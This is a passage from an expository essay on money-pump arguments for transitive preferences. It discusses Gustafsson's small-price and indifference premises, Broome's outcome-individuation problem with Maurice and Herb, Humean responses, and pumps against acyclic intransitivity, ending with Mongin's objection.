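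Fun may also wear off, which helps the trader. Suppose the trader charges a penny a swap, and each swap is worth 2 pence in fun during the first round, a penny during the second and nothing from the third round on. The agent gains 3 pence in the first round, breaks even in the second, and loses 3 pence in every round after that. If it would pay 4 pence for the good it prefers, it will keep accepting swaps. The trades have then become a money pump, even though the agent is acting on its preferences each time.

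People with ordinary preferences can appear to be money-pumped when their circumstances change. One participant in the forum thread recalls a fictional schoolboy whose classmates freely share their sandwiches with him. When they get hungry later, he sells the sandwiches back to them. They pay for sandwiches they could have kept, but they weren't hungry when they gave them away, and they enjoyed being generous. Another participant compares them to anyone who gives money to a beggar and feels better for it. The boy exploits a change in what his classmates want, and perhaps their failure to foresee it, rather than cyclic preferences.

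### The traveller

Variety is a deeper problem for the calculation, because it concerns what the agent's preferences are about. The forum thread includes a joke about toll roads, whose customers pay once to get somewhere and again to come home. The joke works because nobody thinks a driver's only aim for the trip was to be where she is at the end of the day.

The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* raises a serious objection using a similar case. A traveller in city A pays to go to B, then to C, then back to A, and repeats the trip a thousand times. An observer who records only where she ends up concludes that she has cyclic preferences among the cities, but she may instead value the route she takes between them. Being in A after a tour of B and C is then a different outcome from having stayed in A, and probably a better one.

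The sum 3(p − f) may badly understate what she has gained, because it adds up the pleasure of three separate journeys. The whole tour may be worth more to her than the sum of its parts, and a second visit to B may delight her only because she has been to C in the meantime. If she is content to have bought the tour at the price she paid, a money-pump argument gives no grounds for criticising her behaviour.

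This defends the traveller but not cyclic preferences, because preferences about histories can also form a cycle. Let X be a month spent touring all three cities, Y a month in A, and Z a month divided between B and C. If she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, her preferences are transitive, and she simply has a taste for travel that she is willing to pay for. But suppose she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Before she leaves home, a travel agent can offer her a series of trades. She starts with a voucher for X, swaps it for one for Z, swaps that for one for Y, and finally pays a penny to get the voucher for X back. She can't say that the trading took her on a journey, because she hasn't left home yet. She will have the same month she would have had without trading, and a penny less.

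Even here we have to assume that she doesn't care about the history of her vouchers. If every past trade mattered to her, she could never get back to the option she started with, so no trader could sell it back to her and leave her worse off. The assumption is mild for most people, since someone who loves touring cities rarely cares how many times she exchanged the voucher. Whether a rational agent may distinguish outcomes that finely is a separate question.

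*On Money-Pump Arguments* goes further and argues that a trader's offers exploit an agent only if they match what the agent values, and that the agent may interpret a series of trades as worthwhile even if the trader does not. If the trader could also control the agent's interpretation, it would be unsurprising that he could exploit the agent. This is a good reason not to infer cyclic preferences from someone's travel purchases. It has less force against the money-pump argument itself, which starts from an agent's preferences among complete outcomes and concerns what would happen if someone made the agent certain offers. The trader only needs to offer what the agent itself regards as the same outcome with something missing, so he doesn't have to impose an interpretation.

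### Paying in something else

The agent's loss need not be money. Gustafsson writes that there is no special relationship between money and rationality, and that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer to have more of it. Examples usually use money only because it suits a story about exploitation. The argument needs a souring of A, meaning a slightly worse version of A, and it could be worse in any of the many things the agent may care about. Gustafsson says the loss must be "in some currency you care about".

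The department head could therefore pump Mr. S. even if Mr. S. had taken a vow of poverty. For each change of post, the head could ask for an extra hour of committee work or move him to a slightly darker office. The person who began the forum thread suggests that pumps may be common but hard to notice because those running them collect labour, time, affection, attention or status. This is speculative, and time and affection are harder to measure than money, but it is consistent with the argument.

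The person who collects the money doesn't need bad motives either. Dougherty says his ice-cream seller might be a kindly old man who only wants to get people the ice cream they want, and who charges a fee only as a token gesture. Jones would still end up with less money and nothing in return.

When Mr. S. sees that his cyclic preferences are costing him money, he might decide that he cares more about the preferences than the money, and accept the fees as a worthwhile expense. But here too, the department head could take something else that Mr. S. still minded losing. Mr. S. would have to give up a great deal to keep his three preferences about professorships safely, because he would have to stop caring about everything that anyone could take from him in small amounts while leaving his post unchanged.

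The definition of souring also covers enjoyment. If each swap gives the agent pleasure, "C, less 3p, with the pleasure" is not a souring of C, because it is better in one respect. The trader hasn't yet produced the kind of loss that the argument needs, so the argument doesn't count against the agent. In the forum thread, one commenter remarked that we can always deny that someone was pumped by saying that he enjoyed it. Another replied that the victim of a real pump ends up with strictly less than at the start, "including intangibles". A third objected that if every fleeting gratification counts as a gain, few of the cycles that people actually go round will qualify, and the pump becomes "a fairly useless model". That may well be true of the pump as an account of everyday behaviour, but Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible situation in which the agent's preferences lead to a pure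 loss, with no intangible gains.

### Is every preference worth a small loss?

To replace money with sourings, we need to know that a suitable souring exists. Gustafsson secures this with the small-price premise from his list, which he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference:

If X ≻ Y, then there is a souring X⁻ of X such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.

The premise is that an agent who strictly prefers one good to another will pay at least some small amount to get it. Without this premise, an agent could avoid every pump by refusing to pay anything for the goods it prefers. Dougherty does something similar by letting Jones name her own price, so long as she pays something. His seller notes that she will want to trade if her preference is "non-negligible", which leaves open what to say about a negligible one.

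The premise can be weakened, because a pump with a single payment needs a margin in only one of the agent's three preferences. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences would perhaps pay nothing to avoid a single extra lump that she can't taste, but she would surely pay a penny to have three lumps instead of one. A trader can start her off with three lumps and use the upfront pump. She pays a penny to keep them because she foresees that she would otherwise end up with one. To avoid being pumped by having no margins, an agent must have none anywhere in its cycle.

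#### An agent that will pay nothing

Suppose a shopper picks a blue pen over a black one whenever they are otherwise alike, but wouldn't pay a penny more for it. She doesn't violate Gustafsson's premise just by having this preference, because the souring can be in any respect that matters to her. If she would take a blue pen with a slightly scratchy nib over a smooth black one, she prefers blue by a margin, which we can measure by how scratchy a nib she would accept. She violates the premise only if she uses colour purely to break ties, so that the smallest loss of any other kind outweighs it, and if colour itself doesn't come in better and worse shades.

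Now suppose her tie-breaker is cyclic, so that she picks blue over black, black over green, and green over blue. She will swap pens for free as often as anyone asks, but she will never give up anything else. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent of this kind and calls it "almost indistinguishable" from one that gives the three options equal utility. A commenter on the post points out a difference. Given the same two options, this agent always picks the same one, while an indifferent agent might pick either. But if swapping takes any time or effort and the agent cares about that, it won't swap at all, and its cycle will show only in choices between options that are equally easy to get.

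Gustafsson can reply that his premise is itself a requirement of rationality. Anyone with cyclic preferences is then irrational, either because they prefer by a margin and can be pumped or because they violate the premise. But this requirement would make tie-breaking preferences irrational in general, including those of the shopper who merely prefers blue to black and has no cycle. She doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. Most preferences that anyone would bother to argue about do come with a margin, but requiring one for every strict preference seems too strong as a rule for all rational agents.

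In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz make a weaker assumption, that the agent would still prefer A to B if it had to pay a small amount for A. Their argument therefore applies only to cycles in which the agent would pay to satisfy at least one of the preferences. It doesn't cover the shopper with circular tie-breakers, but it also doesn't imply that using a tie-breaker is irrational.

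#### Goods with no small units

A different worry is that the agent would accept a small enough loss, but no loss that small is possible. Gustafsson considers agents that care only about discrete things, such as money in its smallest denomination or the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. If the smallest coin is a penny and A is not worth a whole penny more than B to the agent, the trader can't charge less than a penny to swap B for A.

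The trader can ask the agent to risk a coin rather than hand one over. Gustafsson suggests replacing his premise with a lottery version, on which, if X ≻ Y, there is a souring X⁻ and a probability q, less than 1, such that the agent prefers to Y a lottery that gives it X with probability q and X⁻ otherwise. Suppose that the agent won't give up a penny for A but would accept a one-in-ten chance of having to. The trader can then make every swap in the cycle free except the last, which carries that chance. He gets nothing in most rounds, but he also risks nothing, and after fifty rounds the probability that the agent has paid at least once is about 99.5 per cent. The Principle of Unexploitability would have to be extended to cover a risk of loss as well as a certain loss, which seems a natural extension.

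However, the new premise assumes more than it seems to. Suppose that X is better than Y, but even the smallest souring of X, X⁻, is worse than Y. The premise then implies that some mixture of X and X⁻ is still better than Y. This is half of the continuity condition of expected utility theory, restricted to cases where the worst option is a souring of the best. Gustafsson stresses that his original premise is different from continuity, but for agents with discrete concerns, the argument against cycles needs part of continuity, the condition he finds hardest to defend.

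*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that chances don't come in arbitrarily small sizes either, because a lottery needs a physical way of producing the right probability. If the probability had to be one divided by Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out in full, no one could flip enough coins. A participant in the discussion suggests that a one-in-a-billion chance should be small enough for practical purposes, and the reply is that only the agent can decide what is small enough for it. That is fair, but physical limits don't settle the matter, because Gustafsson requires only that the relevant sourings be possible. A greater problem for him is an agent, also mentioned in the post, that refuses every chance of loss, however remote, and so violates the lottery version of the premise too.

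#### An agent with nothing to take

*On Money-Pump Arguments* raises the worry that all money pumps depend on some resource that the agent values and that can be ranked from less to more, and that Gustafsson has kept this resource while dropping the word "money". The post paraphrases his premise as the claim that any state one values can be made better or worse by an arbitrary amount. His premise is weaker than that, because it doesn't mention improvements and requires only one small enough loss, in whatever respect suits the pair of options. The resource can be committee hours for Mr. S. and the warmth of the cup for the coffee drinker, and no single scale has to apply to everything an agent values.

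Still, the agent must have something besides the options themselves that it would mind losing. Imagine an agent that cares only whether a lamp is red, green or blue, and not about shades, brightness, time or its own continued existence. It prefers red to green, green to blue and blue to red. A trader can keep changing the lamp's colour, but when he returns it to red, the agent has lost nothing it cares about. Gustafsson's premise would count this agent as irrational merely for preferring red to green, since there is no souring of red to put between them. It would also count the agent as irrational if its ranking of the three colours were transitive.

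If anything is wrong with the lamp-watcher's cycle, we have to explain the fault without appealing to a trader. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy argues that the fault is the agent's inability to make a choice that satisfies it, and that exploitability is "indicative, not constitutive" of this fault. The lamp-watcher can't be exploited, but if it had to choose one colour for good, it would have the same difficulty as Mr. S. with his three posts.

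## When do two outcomes count as the same?

The traveller with the vouchers could have escaped the travel agent by caring about every past trade, and any victim of a money pump could use the same defence. The argument requires two outcomes that differ only by a penny, and whether such outcomes exist depends on how finely we describe outcomes.

An outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If we leave something out, preferences that look cyclic may be sensible. But if we may include anything, we can remove every apparent cycle by redescribing the outcomes, so transitivity rules out no preferences.

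### Home, Rome and the mountains

The best-known example comes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). As Filipović (2024) retells it in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, a man called Maurice has three preferences:

- He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him.
- He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him.
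- He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.

Maurice thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, but he seems to know what he is doing.

The cycle depends on treating "staying at home" as a single outcome. Maurice cares about cowardice, so it belongs in the description, and there are then two ways of staying at home. From best to worst, he ranks his options as follows:

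1. staying at home without being a coward
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home and being a coward

This ranking is transitive. It looked like a cycle only because home comes both first and last.

The upfront pump would not exploit Maurice either. Suppose he is at home, and a trader offers to leave him there for a penny. If Maurice declines, the trader will offer him Rome, and then mountaineering. Maurice foresees that he would go mountaineering rather than be a coward, and that he would therefore accept Rome when it was offered. He would rather pay a penny to stay at home than go to Rome, so he pays. He could have stayed at home for free by refusing every offer, but that would have been cowardly, so the penny bought him a way to stay at home without being a coward. If he thinks it is also cowardly to pay to avoid being offered mountaineering, he declines the first offer,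 goes to Rome and pays nothing.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls a similar case from Amartya Sen. A guest may choose one of two desserts, and her host will have the other. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Here taking the big apple has to count as two different outcomes, because it is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one. Such cases are easy to construct because they need only a consideration that matters in some comparisons and not in others.

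### The mother and the coin

Leaving a good out of the description of outcomes can also make preferences look irrational when they contain no cycle. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses Mark Machina's 1989 example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would slightly rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a fair coin for it.

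Her preferences are transitive, but they seem to conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose that Ben getting the treat has a utility of 2 for her, and Abbie getting it has a utility of 1. The coin gives each child an even chance, so tossing it has an expected utility of 1½, and she should give the treat to Ben. No other utilities would make tossing the coin the best option, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both.

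The mother prefers tossing the coin because it is a fair way to decide, but the calculation leaves fairness out. If a fair draw adds 2 to the utility of either result, tossing the coin has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3½, and her preference makes sense. The textbook says it would be absurd to claim that rational agents can't value fairness.

A trader who left fairness out would also misjudge the mother. Suppose Ben is going to get the treat, and the trader charges her a penny to toss the coin instead. It comes up heads, so the treat is Abbie's. The trader then offers to give it to Ben for another penny. If the mother cared only about who gets the treat, she would accept, and would have paid twopence for what she had at the start. But giving the treat to Ben after Abbie has won the toss would be unfair, so she refuses.

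### If anything may go into an outcome

The method that removed the cycle from Maurice's preferences can do the same for anyone's. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has no good reason for this; he just likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are two different outcomes. He then ranks the first above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the second, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

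If we label every option with its alternative in this way, no choices between two options could reveal a cycle. "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" can only be offered against "Renault when the alternative is Fiat", so each labelled option appears in exactly one possible choice, and a cycle requires the same option to appear in two. Broome saw this danger when he asked "Where will it all end?" about such redescriptions.

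The textbook treats emptiness as a less serious problem. It accepts that, for any pattern of behaviour, we can imagine an agent with a basic desire to behave in just that way. But many good scientific theories make no predictions without background assumptions, and we often know what people want. Players at the world chess championship, for example, want to win. This is a fair defence of expected utility theory as a description of behaviour, but it helps the money-pump argument less, because that argument is supposed to show that someone is irrational regardless of what they want.

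An agent with the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can use the same method against the upfront pump. When the trader offers A⁻ for A, the agent describes the offer as "A⁻ when I could have kept A", which it likes less than B. It declines, takes B at the next offer, and pays nothing. Schick suggested this defence in 1986. To answer it, a defender of the money-pump argument has to say which differences between outcomes count.

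### Required indifference

Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Broome had earlier proposed that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. These rules nearly coincide, but they differ when two outcomes are so different in kind that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. It is then not rational to prefer either outcome, so Broome's rule treats them as the same despite this difference. Gustafsson's rule keeps them distinct because a preferential gap is not indifference.

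Under either rule, Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes, provided that turning down the mountains really would be cowardly and that he may rationally care about this. But if rationality requires Herb to be indifferent between Fiat with one alternative and Fiat with another, both rules treat the two versions of Fiat as a single outcome, and his preferences are cyclic again. Broome also considers keeping such outcomes distinct but requiring indifference between them. Herb's preferences would still violate transitivity, because he would prefer one version of Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the other version of Fiat, while being indifferent between the two versions.

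The coffee drinker raises a technical difficulty for Gustafsson's rule. She can't taste a difference of one lump, so perhaps rationality requires her to be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. The rule would then make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, so one would have to be the same as three. But she may prefer three lumps to one, which makes them different outcomes. Gustafsson replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three but two lumps don't. Since she can notice this difference, rationality doesn't require her to be indifferent between one lump and two. The reply seems right, but under the rule, whether two outcomes are the same still depends on how we decide when indifference is required.

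### An agent that minds being pumped

Under Gustafsson's rule, an agent that refuses the upfront pump needs to show that it may rationally care whether it could have kept A. Gustafsson argues that caring about this is irrational. At the third offer of the simple pump, for example, the agent has B and can get A⁻, but it can no longer keep A for free. He argues that this lost opportunity is a sunk cost, a past loss that no present choice can recover, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer B to A⁻.

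The upfront pump is harder for Gustafsson because the trader asks for the penny first, while the agent still has A and hasn't lost anything. He considers what the agent would do if it declined. The trader would then have no further chance to pump it, so its dislike of being pumped would no longer affect its choices. It would take C at the last offer, and would therefore take B at the one before. The agent therefore knows at the first offer that it will not keep A for free. It should treat A as already lost and compare A⁻ with B as if A had never been available.

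This position is odd in one respect. Under the argument, cyclic preferences are irrational because they make the agent pay for what it could have kept, yet the agent isn't allowed to care about that. Gustafsson answers that the agent does care about money, so it is irrational to pay for something it could have for free, but not necessarily irrational to pay once the free option is gone.

His answer covers an agent that dislikes being pumped for its own sake. But someone might find it humiliating to hand a penny to a smirking department head, and humiliation seems to belong in an outcome as much as cowardice does. If the humiliation outweighs the preference for A over B, that person will decline the first offer. The argument would then need a trader whom nobody minds paying, such as Dougherty's kindly ice-cream seller. (An agent may also say that it cares about keeping to its plans, which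 is a form of resolute choice.)

### Options that nobody could offer together

If the alternatives are part of an outcome, some pairs of outcomes can never be on offer together. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", because if he could go mountaineering, Rome would not be the only alternative. A preference between these two is *non-practical*, meaning no possible choice corresponds to it.

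The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences applies only if the pump is possible, and non-practical preferences, which are between outcomes that can't be on offer together, can make it impossible. Let H be staying at home when the only alternative is visiting Rome. Suppose that Maurice prefers H to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to H. These preferences form a real cycle, but no trader can use the upfront pump on him, because the last offer would require him to choose between mountaineering and H. If mountaineering is on offer, Rome isn't the only alternative to staying at home.

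Gustafsson answers with his rule about indifference. The two ways of staying at home differ in what else was on offer and in whether Maurice is a coward. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may rationally care about the cowardice but not about the alternative as such. Maurice must then be indifferent between "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome" and "staying at home without being a coward", so the rule treats these as the same outcome. He could face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, for example if he had already climbed the same mountain twice that summer. The trader can therefore still use the pump.

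To use this answer elsewhere, we need a further feature that explains why the alternative matters and that could be present without it. Sen's guest cares about rudeness, and she could take the big apple without being rude if her host had said that she preferred small ones. Machina's mother is a harder case, because expected utility theory usually assumes that we can form a lottery between any two outcomes. If one outcome is "Abbie gets the treat without any draw" and the other is "Ben gets the treat without any draw", a lottery between them would be a draw whose results came about without a draw, which is logically impossible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this as a drawback of fine descriptions, because it removes a popular way of measuring utility and a popular argument for the theory. The problem is most serious for conditions about gambles, such as independence, whereas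 the upfront pump against cycles needs no lotteries.

Gustafsson discusses a stranger version of the problem, from population ethics. Compare three populations:

- A: many people with excellent lives
- A+: the same people, plus a great many others whose lives are barely worth living
- Z: the same people as in A+, all with lives barely worth living, but slightly better than the worst lives in A+

Many people prefer A to Z, Z to A+, and A+ to A. Someone might defend this cycle by claiming that a person could have come into existence only through their actual causal history. If so, a series of offers would lead to the extra people in A+ and Z by different routes, so they could not be the same people, and the pump would be impossible. Gustafsson replies that nobody thinks a person could have died in only one way, and that there is no better reason to think a person could have come to exist in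 only one way.

### May reason judge what we care about?

Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what an agent may prefer departs from purely formal decision theory. Much of that theory's appeal was that it seemed to need no such restrictions. Hume held that someone who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger need not be unreasonable. *Moderate Humeans* agree that no preference is irrational on its own, but hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including cycles.

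Broome argues that this position is unstable. On Mamou's reconstruction, moderate Humeans have to stop people like Herb from splitting outcomes at will, which they can do only by forbidding certain distinctions or requiring indifference. Either way, they tell Herb that he may not prefer one version of Fiat to the other, which is a judgement on a single preference. If they refuse to make that judgement, they must allow any pattern of practical preferences. Broome concludes that they must either become extreme Humeans, who allow everything, or stop being Humeans.

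A Humean has an answer in Herb's case. If Herb's only objective is a higher return, and both versions of Fiat bring the same return, then he is indifferent between them by his own standards, and nobody has to impose indifference on him. But this answer doesn't cover an investor who cares which shares he turned down.

Those who accept Broome's limit have to say which differences may matter. Broome says the differences must affect how good the outcome is. Filipović tests this by giving Maurice a new reason to prefer the mountains to staying at home. At home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit any. If feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat does not count as well. If it doesn't, Maurice would have to ignore something that matters to him, and he may wonder what he gains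 from being rational. Judgements about what is cowardly also vary from place to place, so two people with the same preferences and the same reasons for them might differ in whether they are rational.

Mamou denies that any of this threatens the moderate Humean. On his view, decision theory only tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent, given a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can describe his holiday with three outcomes or with four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. A separate theory is needed to choose between them. Philip Pettit had argued in 1991 that decision theory depends on an outside account of when outcomes are the same. He thought that people desire things for their properties, and that our everyday understanding of one another tells us which properties matter. Mamou agrees that decision theory is incomplete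 but doubts that everyday psychology must complete it. Filipović objects that Herb could claim his own description is complete, because the alternatives do matter to him. A separate theory that ruled this out would have to make the judgements that Humeans want to avoid. This seems right, so the original problem remains in Mamou's separate theory.

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) finds "very strong attractions" in Humeanism and tries to save it by using non-practical preferences as a test. One outcome is staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. Maurice can't choose between that outcome and mountaineering, but he can imagine the comparison. If he would prefer staying at home, his preferences are consistent. If he would prefer mountaineering, or had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care about the relation between mountaineering and home, he is irrational. Transitivity therefore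 still rules out some preferences, without any requirement about what Maurice should care about.

Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice but different reasons for them. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her case requires counting Rome as two outcomes, depending on whether she could have stayed at home or gone mountaineering. She therefore seems rational, even though she would fail the test designed for Maurice. Dreier could instead ask her about every comparison of this kind. Mamou thinks this demands too much of her, but a preference is only a disposition to rank two things if the comparison comes up, so she need not have considered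 every comparison already.

Filipović raises a more serious problem, which is that Herb can pass even the extended test. If he has the right imagined preferences to go with his actual ones, Dreier must count him as rational. Dreier's proposal also leaves transitivity without the support of the money pump, because it relies on preferences between things that nobody could offer together, and a trader can't exploit those. Gustafsson can make these preferences exploitable, but only by using the rule about indifference that Humeans reject. Humeans who follow Dreier can still require preferences to be transitive, but they need another argument for that requirement.

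Filipović would give up the fine descriptions and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some domains but not others. Herb could then be irrational about shares and Maurice rational about holidays without anyone splitting an outcome. But someone still has to decide which domains require transitivity, and that seems hard to do without judging which considerations may matter in each.

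## Does the argument reach intransitive preferences that form no cycle?

The money pumps described so far require a cycle of strict preferences, so they don't work on the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between cups that differ by a single lump, which violates transitivity without forming such a cycle. Gustafsson complains that writers often ignore the step from cycles to other violations of transitivity. Unless some pump works on the coffee drinker, the argument supports a ban on cycles but not the full requirement of transitivity.

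### Four kinds of violation

An agent that has X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z but not X ≿ Z either prefers Z to X or has a gap between them. This leaves four kinds of case, and we can illustrate three of them with Mr. S. Let A be his full professorship at $5,000, B his associate professorship at $5,500, and C his assistant professorship at $6,000.

| Preferences | Example |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | Mr. S. as before: the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank between C and A |
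| A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A | a Mr. S. for whom the $1,000 exactly makes up for the difference in rank |
| A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A | the coffee drinker, if A is three lumps, B is one and C is two |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A | a Mr. S. who can compare neighbouring posts but can't rank the top post against the bottom one |

A gap between A and C violates transitivity whenever A ≿ B ≿ C, even if one or both of those relations are indifferences. A gap alone doesn't violate transitivity. The person who can't rank an orange against an apple, or against the apple less a penny, satisfies transitivity because no chain of weak preferences connects the orange to either.

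### Where the pump breaks down

In the upfront pump, the trader's last offer is C in exchange for A, and an agent with cyclic preferences has to accept it. An agent that is indifferent between A and C, or has a preferential gap between them, may keep A instead.

The earlier steps then fail too. Suppose Mr. S. is indifferent between A and C. If he declines B, he may end up with A, which he prefers to B, or with C, which he likes less. He is not required to accept B, so he need not pay at the start to avoid it. The same is true if he has a gap between A and C. The coffee drinker has a positive reason to decline the single lump, because she will then get three lumps or two, and she likes both at least as much as one. She therefore declines, and has no reason to pay a penny for the three lumps she already has.

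A trader might try ordinary swaps instead. Mr. S. doesn't prefer A to C, so he might give up A for C, then pay to get B, then pay again to get A. But he could just as well refuse the first swap. This is a *non-forcing* pump, in which no step is irrational but at least one is optional, so the trader can't be sure it will work.

### Breaking the tie with a small loss

One repair, which Gustafsson credits to a 1990 book by Edward McClennen, turns the indifferences into strict preferences by making one option slightly worse. It requires that if an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers Y to a souring Y⁻ (a slightly worse version of Y), then the agent prefers X to Y⁻.

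For preferences of the form A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, the derivation is short:

1. The agent prefers A to B, so by the small-price premise there is a souring A⁻ with A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
2. The agent is indifferent between C and A, and prefers A to A⁻. By the new premise, C ≻ A⁻.
3. The agent already prefers B to C. Therefore B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, which is a strict cycle.

For Mr. S., A⁻ could be the full professorship at $4,999. Suppose he is an associate professor, and the department head offers to leave him alone for a dollar. If he refuses, the head will offer him the assistant professorship and then the full professorship at $4,999. Mr. S. would accept the last offer if he had turned down the assistant professorship, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship at that salary, so he would accept the assistant professorship first. He would rather pay a dollar to remain an associate professor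 than become an assistant professor, so he pays.

The coffee drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, so the trader needs two sourings to turn these indifferences into strict preferences. Suppose she would pay more than twopence to have three lumps instead of one. She then prefers one lump for nothing to two lumps for a penny, because they taste the same to her and the first is cheaper. She prefers two lumps for a penny to three for twopence for the same reason. But she prefers three lumps for twopence to one for nothing, because she can taste that difference and values it at more than twopence. These preferences form a cycle, so the upfront pump works on her.

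### Austin and Boston

The new premise, that C ≻ A⁻ if C ∼ A and A ≻ A⁻, is a special case of transitivity, so someone who doubts that preferences must be transitive may doubt it too. Gustafsson gives an example that goes back to Frank Restle's 1961 work. You can have a free trip to Austin, a free trip to Boston, or a trip to Boston that costs $1. You prefer the free trip to Boston to the one that costs $1. But you might be indifferent between the trip to Austin and either trip to Boston, because a dollar seems too little to settle a choice between two cities.

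These preferences have the same form as the coffee drinker's, with one strict preference and two indifferences. Replying that the dollar must break the tie assumes what we set out to prove. Gustafsson concedes this and argues instead that an indifference that persists despite small losses behaves just like a preferential gap, so a variant of his pump against gaps will work against it. This is a fair answer, but the case against the traveller then depends on the premises of the argument for completeness, some of which are more contentious than those used against cycles.

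The coffee drinker can't justify ignoring a small sum of money as easily as the traveller can. Austin and Boston differ in many ways that a dollar may not outweigh, but two cups that taste the same to her differ in nothing else she cares about. If one costs a penny more, the price is her only reason to choose between them.

Gustafsson also has a pump that uses a weaker premise, that if the agent is indifferent between two things, improving one doesn't make it worse than the other. The agent may remain indifferent after the improvement. Mr. S. again has A, and his preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. Let C⁺ be the assistant professorship at $6,001, where we assume he still prefers B to C⁺. The department head offers him A⁻, B, C⁺ and C in turn, and stops as soon as he accepts one.

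- At the last offer he may take C or keep A.
- At the third, C⁺ is better than C and at least as good as A, so he should accept it and not risk ending up with C.
- At the second, he prefers B to C⁺, so he would take B.
- At the first, he prefers A⁻ to B, so he pays.

The third step is the weak one, because if Mr. S. is sure that he would keep A, he may see no risk in declining C⁺. The step also depends on completeness, because the weaker premise is only that he doesn't prefer A to C⁺, and without completeness he might have a preferential gap between them. The pump also doesn't work on the coffee drinker, because she is indifferent between one lump and two, and so may prefer a slightly improved version of two lumps to one. The pump supports the transitivity of strict preference (if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z), which she satisfies.

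### Three tickets

In *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* (2010), Gustafsson proposed a repair that replaces the three options with three gambles on the same events and needs no assumption about what breaks a tie.

Let a wheel stop on red, blue or green with equal chances. The coffee drinker can hold one of three tickets, each of which gives her a cup of coffee that depends on the colour:

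| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | three lumps (A) | one lump (B) | two lumps (C) |
| G₂ | one lump (B) | two lumps (C) | three lumps (A) |
| G₃ | two lumps (C) | three lumps (A) | one lump (B) |

The repair uses a dominance principle. If one gamble gives a result at least as preferred as another's in every event, and a preferred result in some event that has a positive probability, then a rational agent prefers the first gamble. We can check the tickets colour by colour:

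| Comparison | Red | Blue | Green | Dominance gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ against G₂ | A ≻ B | B ∼ C | C ∼ A | G₁ ≻ G₂ |
| G₂ against G₃ | B ∼ C | C ∼ A | A ≻ B | G₂ ≻ G₃ |
| G₃ against G₁ | C ∼ A | A ≻ B | B ∼ C | G₃ ≻ G₁ |

Her preferences among the tickets form a strict cycle, although her preferences among the cups do not. A trader can now give her G₁ and use the upfront pump to make her pay a little to keep it.

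The same tickets work on the Mr. S. who is indifferent between A and C, and on the traveller. In the traveller's case, A is the free trip to Boston, B is the trip to Boston that costs a dollar, and C is the trip to Austin. He can remain indifferent between Austin and either version of Boston, and dominance still produces the cycle. Gustafsson thinks this version doesn't beg the question, because the usual counterexamples to transitivity are not counterexamples to dominance. But he admits that dominance may seem to assume part of independence, the condition on gambles that he later uses transitivity to defend.

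Another reason for unease is that, if the colours are equally likely, each ticket gives the coffee drinker a one-in-three chance of each cup. If she cares only about those chances, she should be indifferent between the tickets, but dominance requires her to prefer one. The argument needs each colour only to be possible, not equally likely, but the example shows how heavily it relies on dominance. Someone who defends her preferences could reject that principle. They would then have to say that she may turn down a ticket that gives her a cup at least as acceptable to her as the other ticket's, whatever colour comes up, and a cup she prefers for at least one colour. That seems hard to accept.

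### Mongin's objection

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle for the sake of argument but objects to how Gustafsson applies it. He compares Gustafsson's tickets to an attempt by Schumm in 1987. Schumm's agent ranks nine objects along three dimensions and has the same intransitive pattern on each dimension, as few people will. Gustafsson replaced the dimensions with events so that one intransitive pattern would be enough. Mongin replies that an agent's preferences may also vary from event to event.

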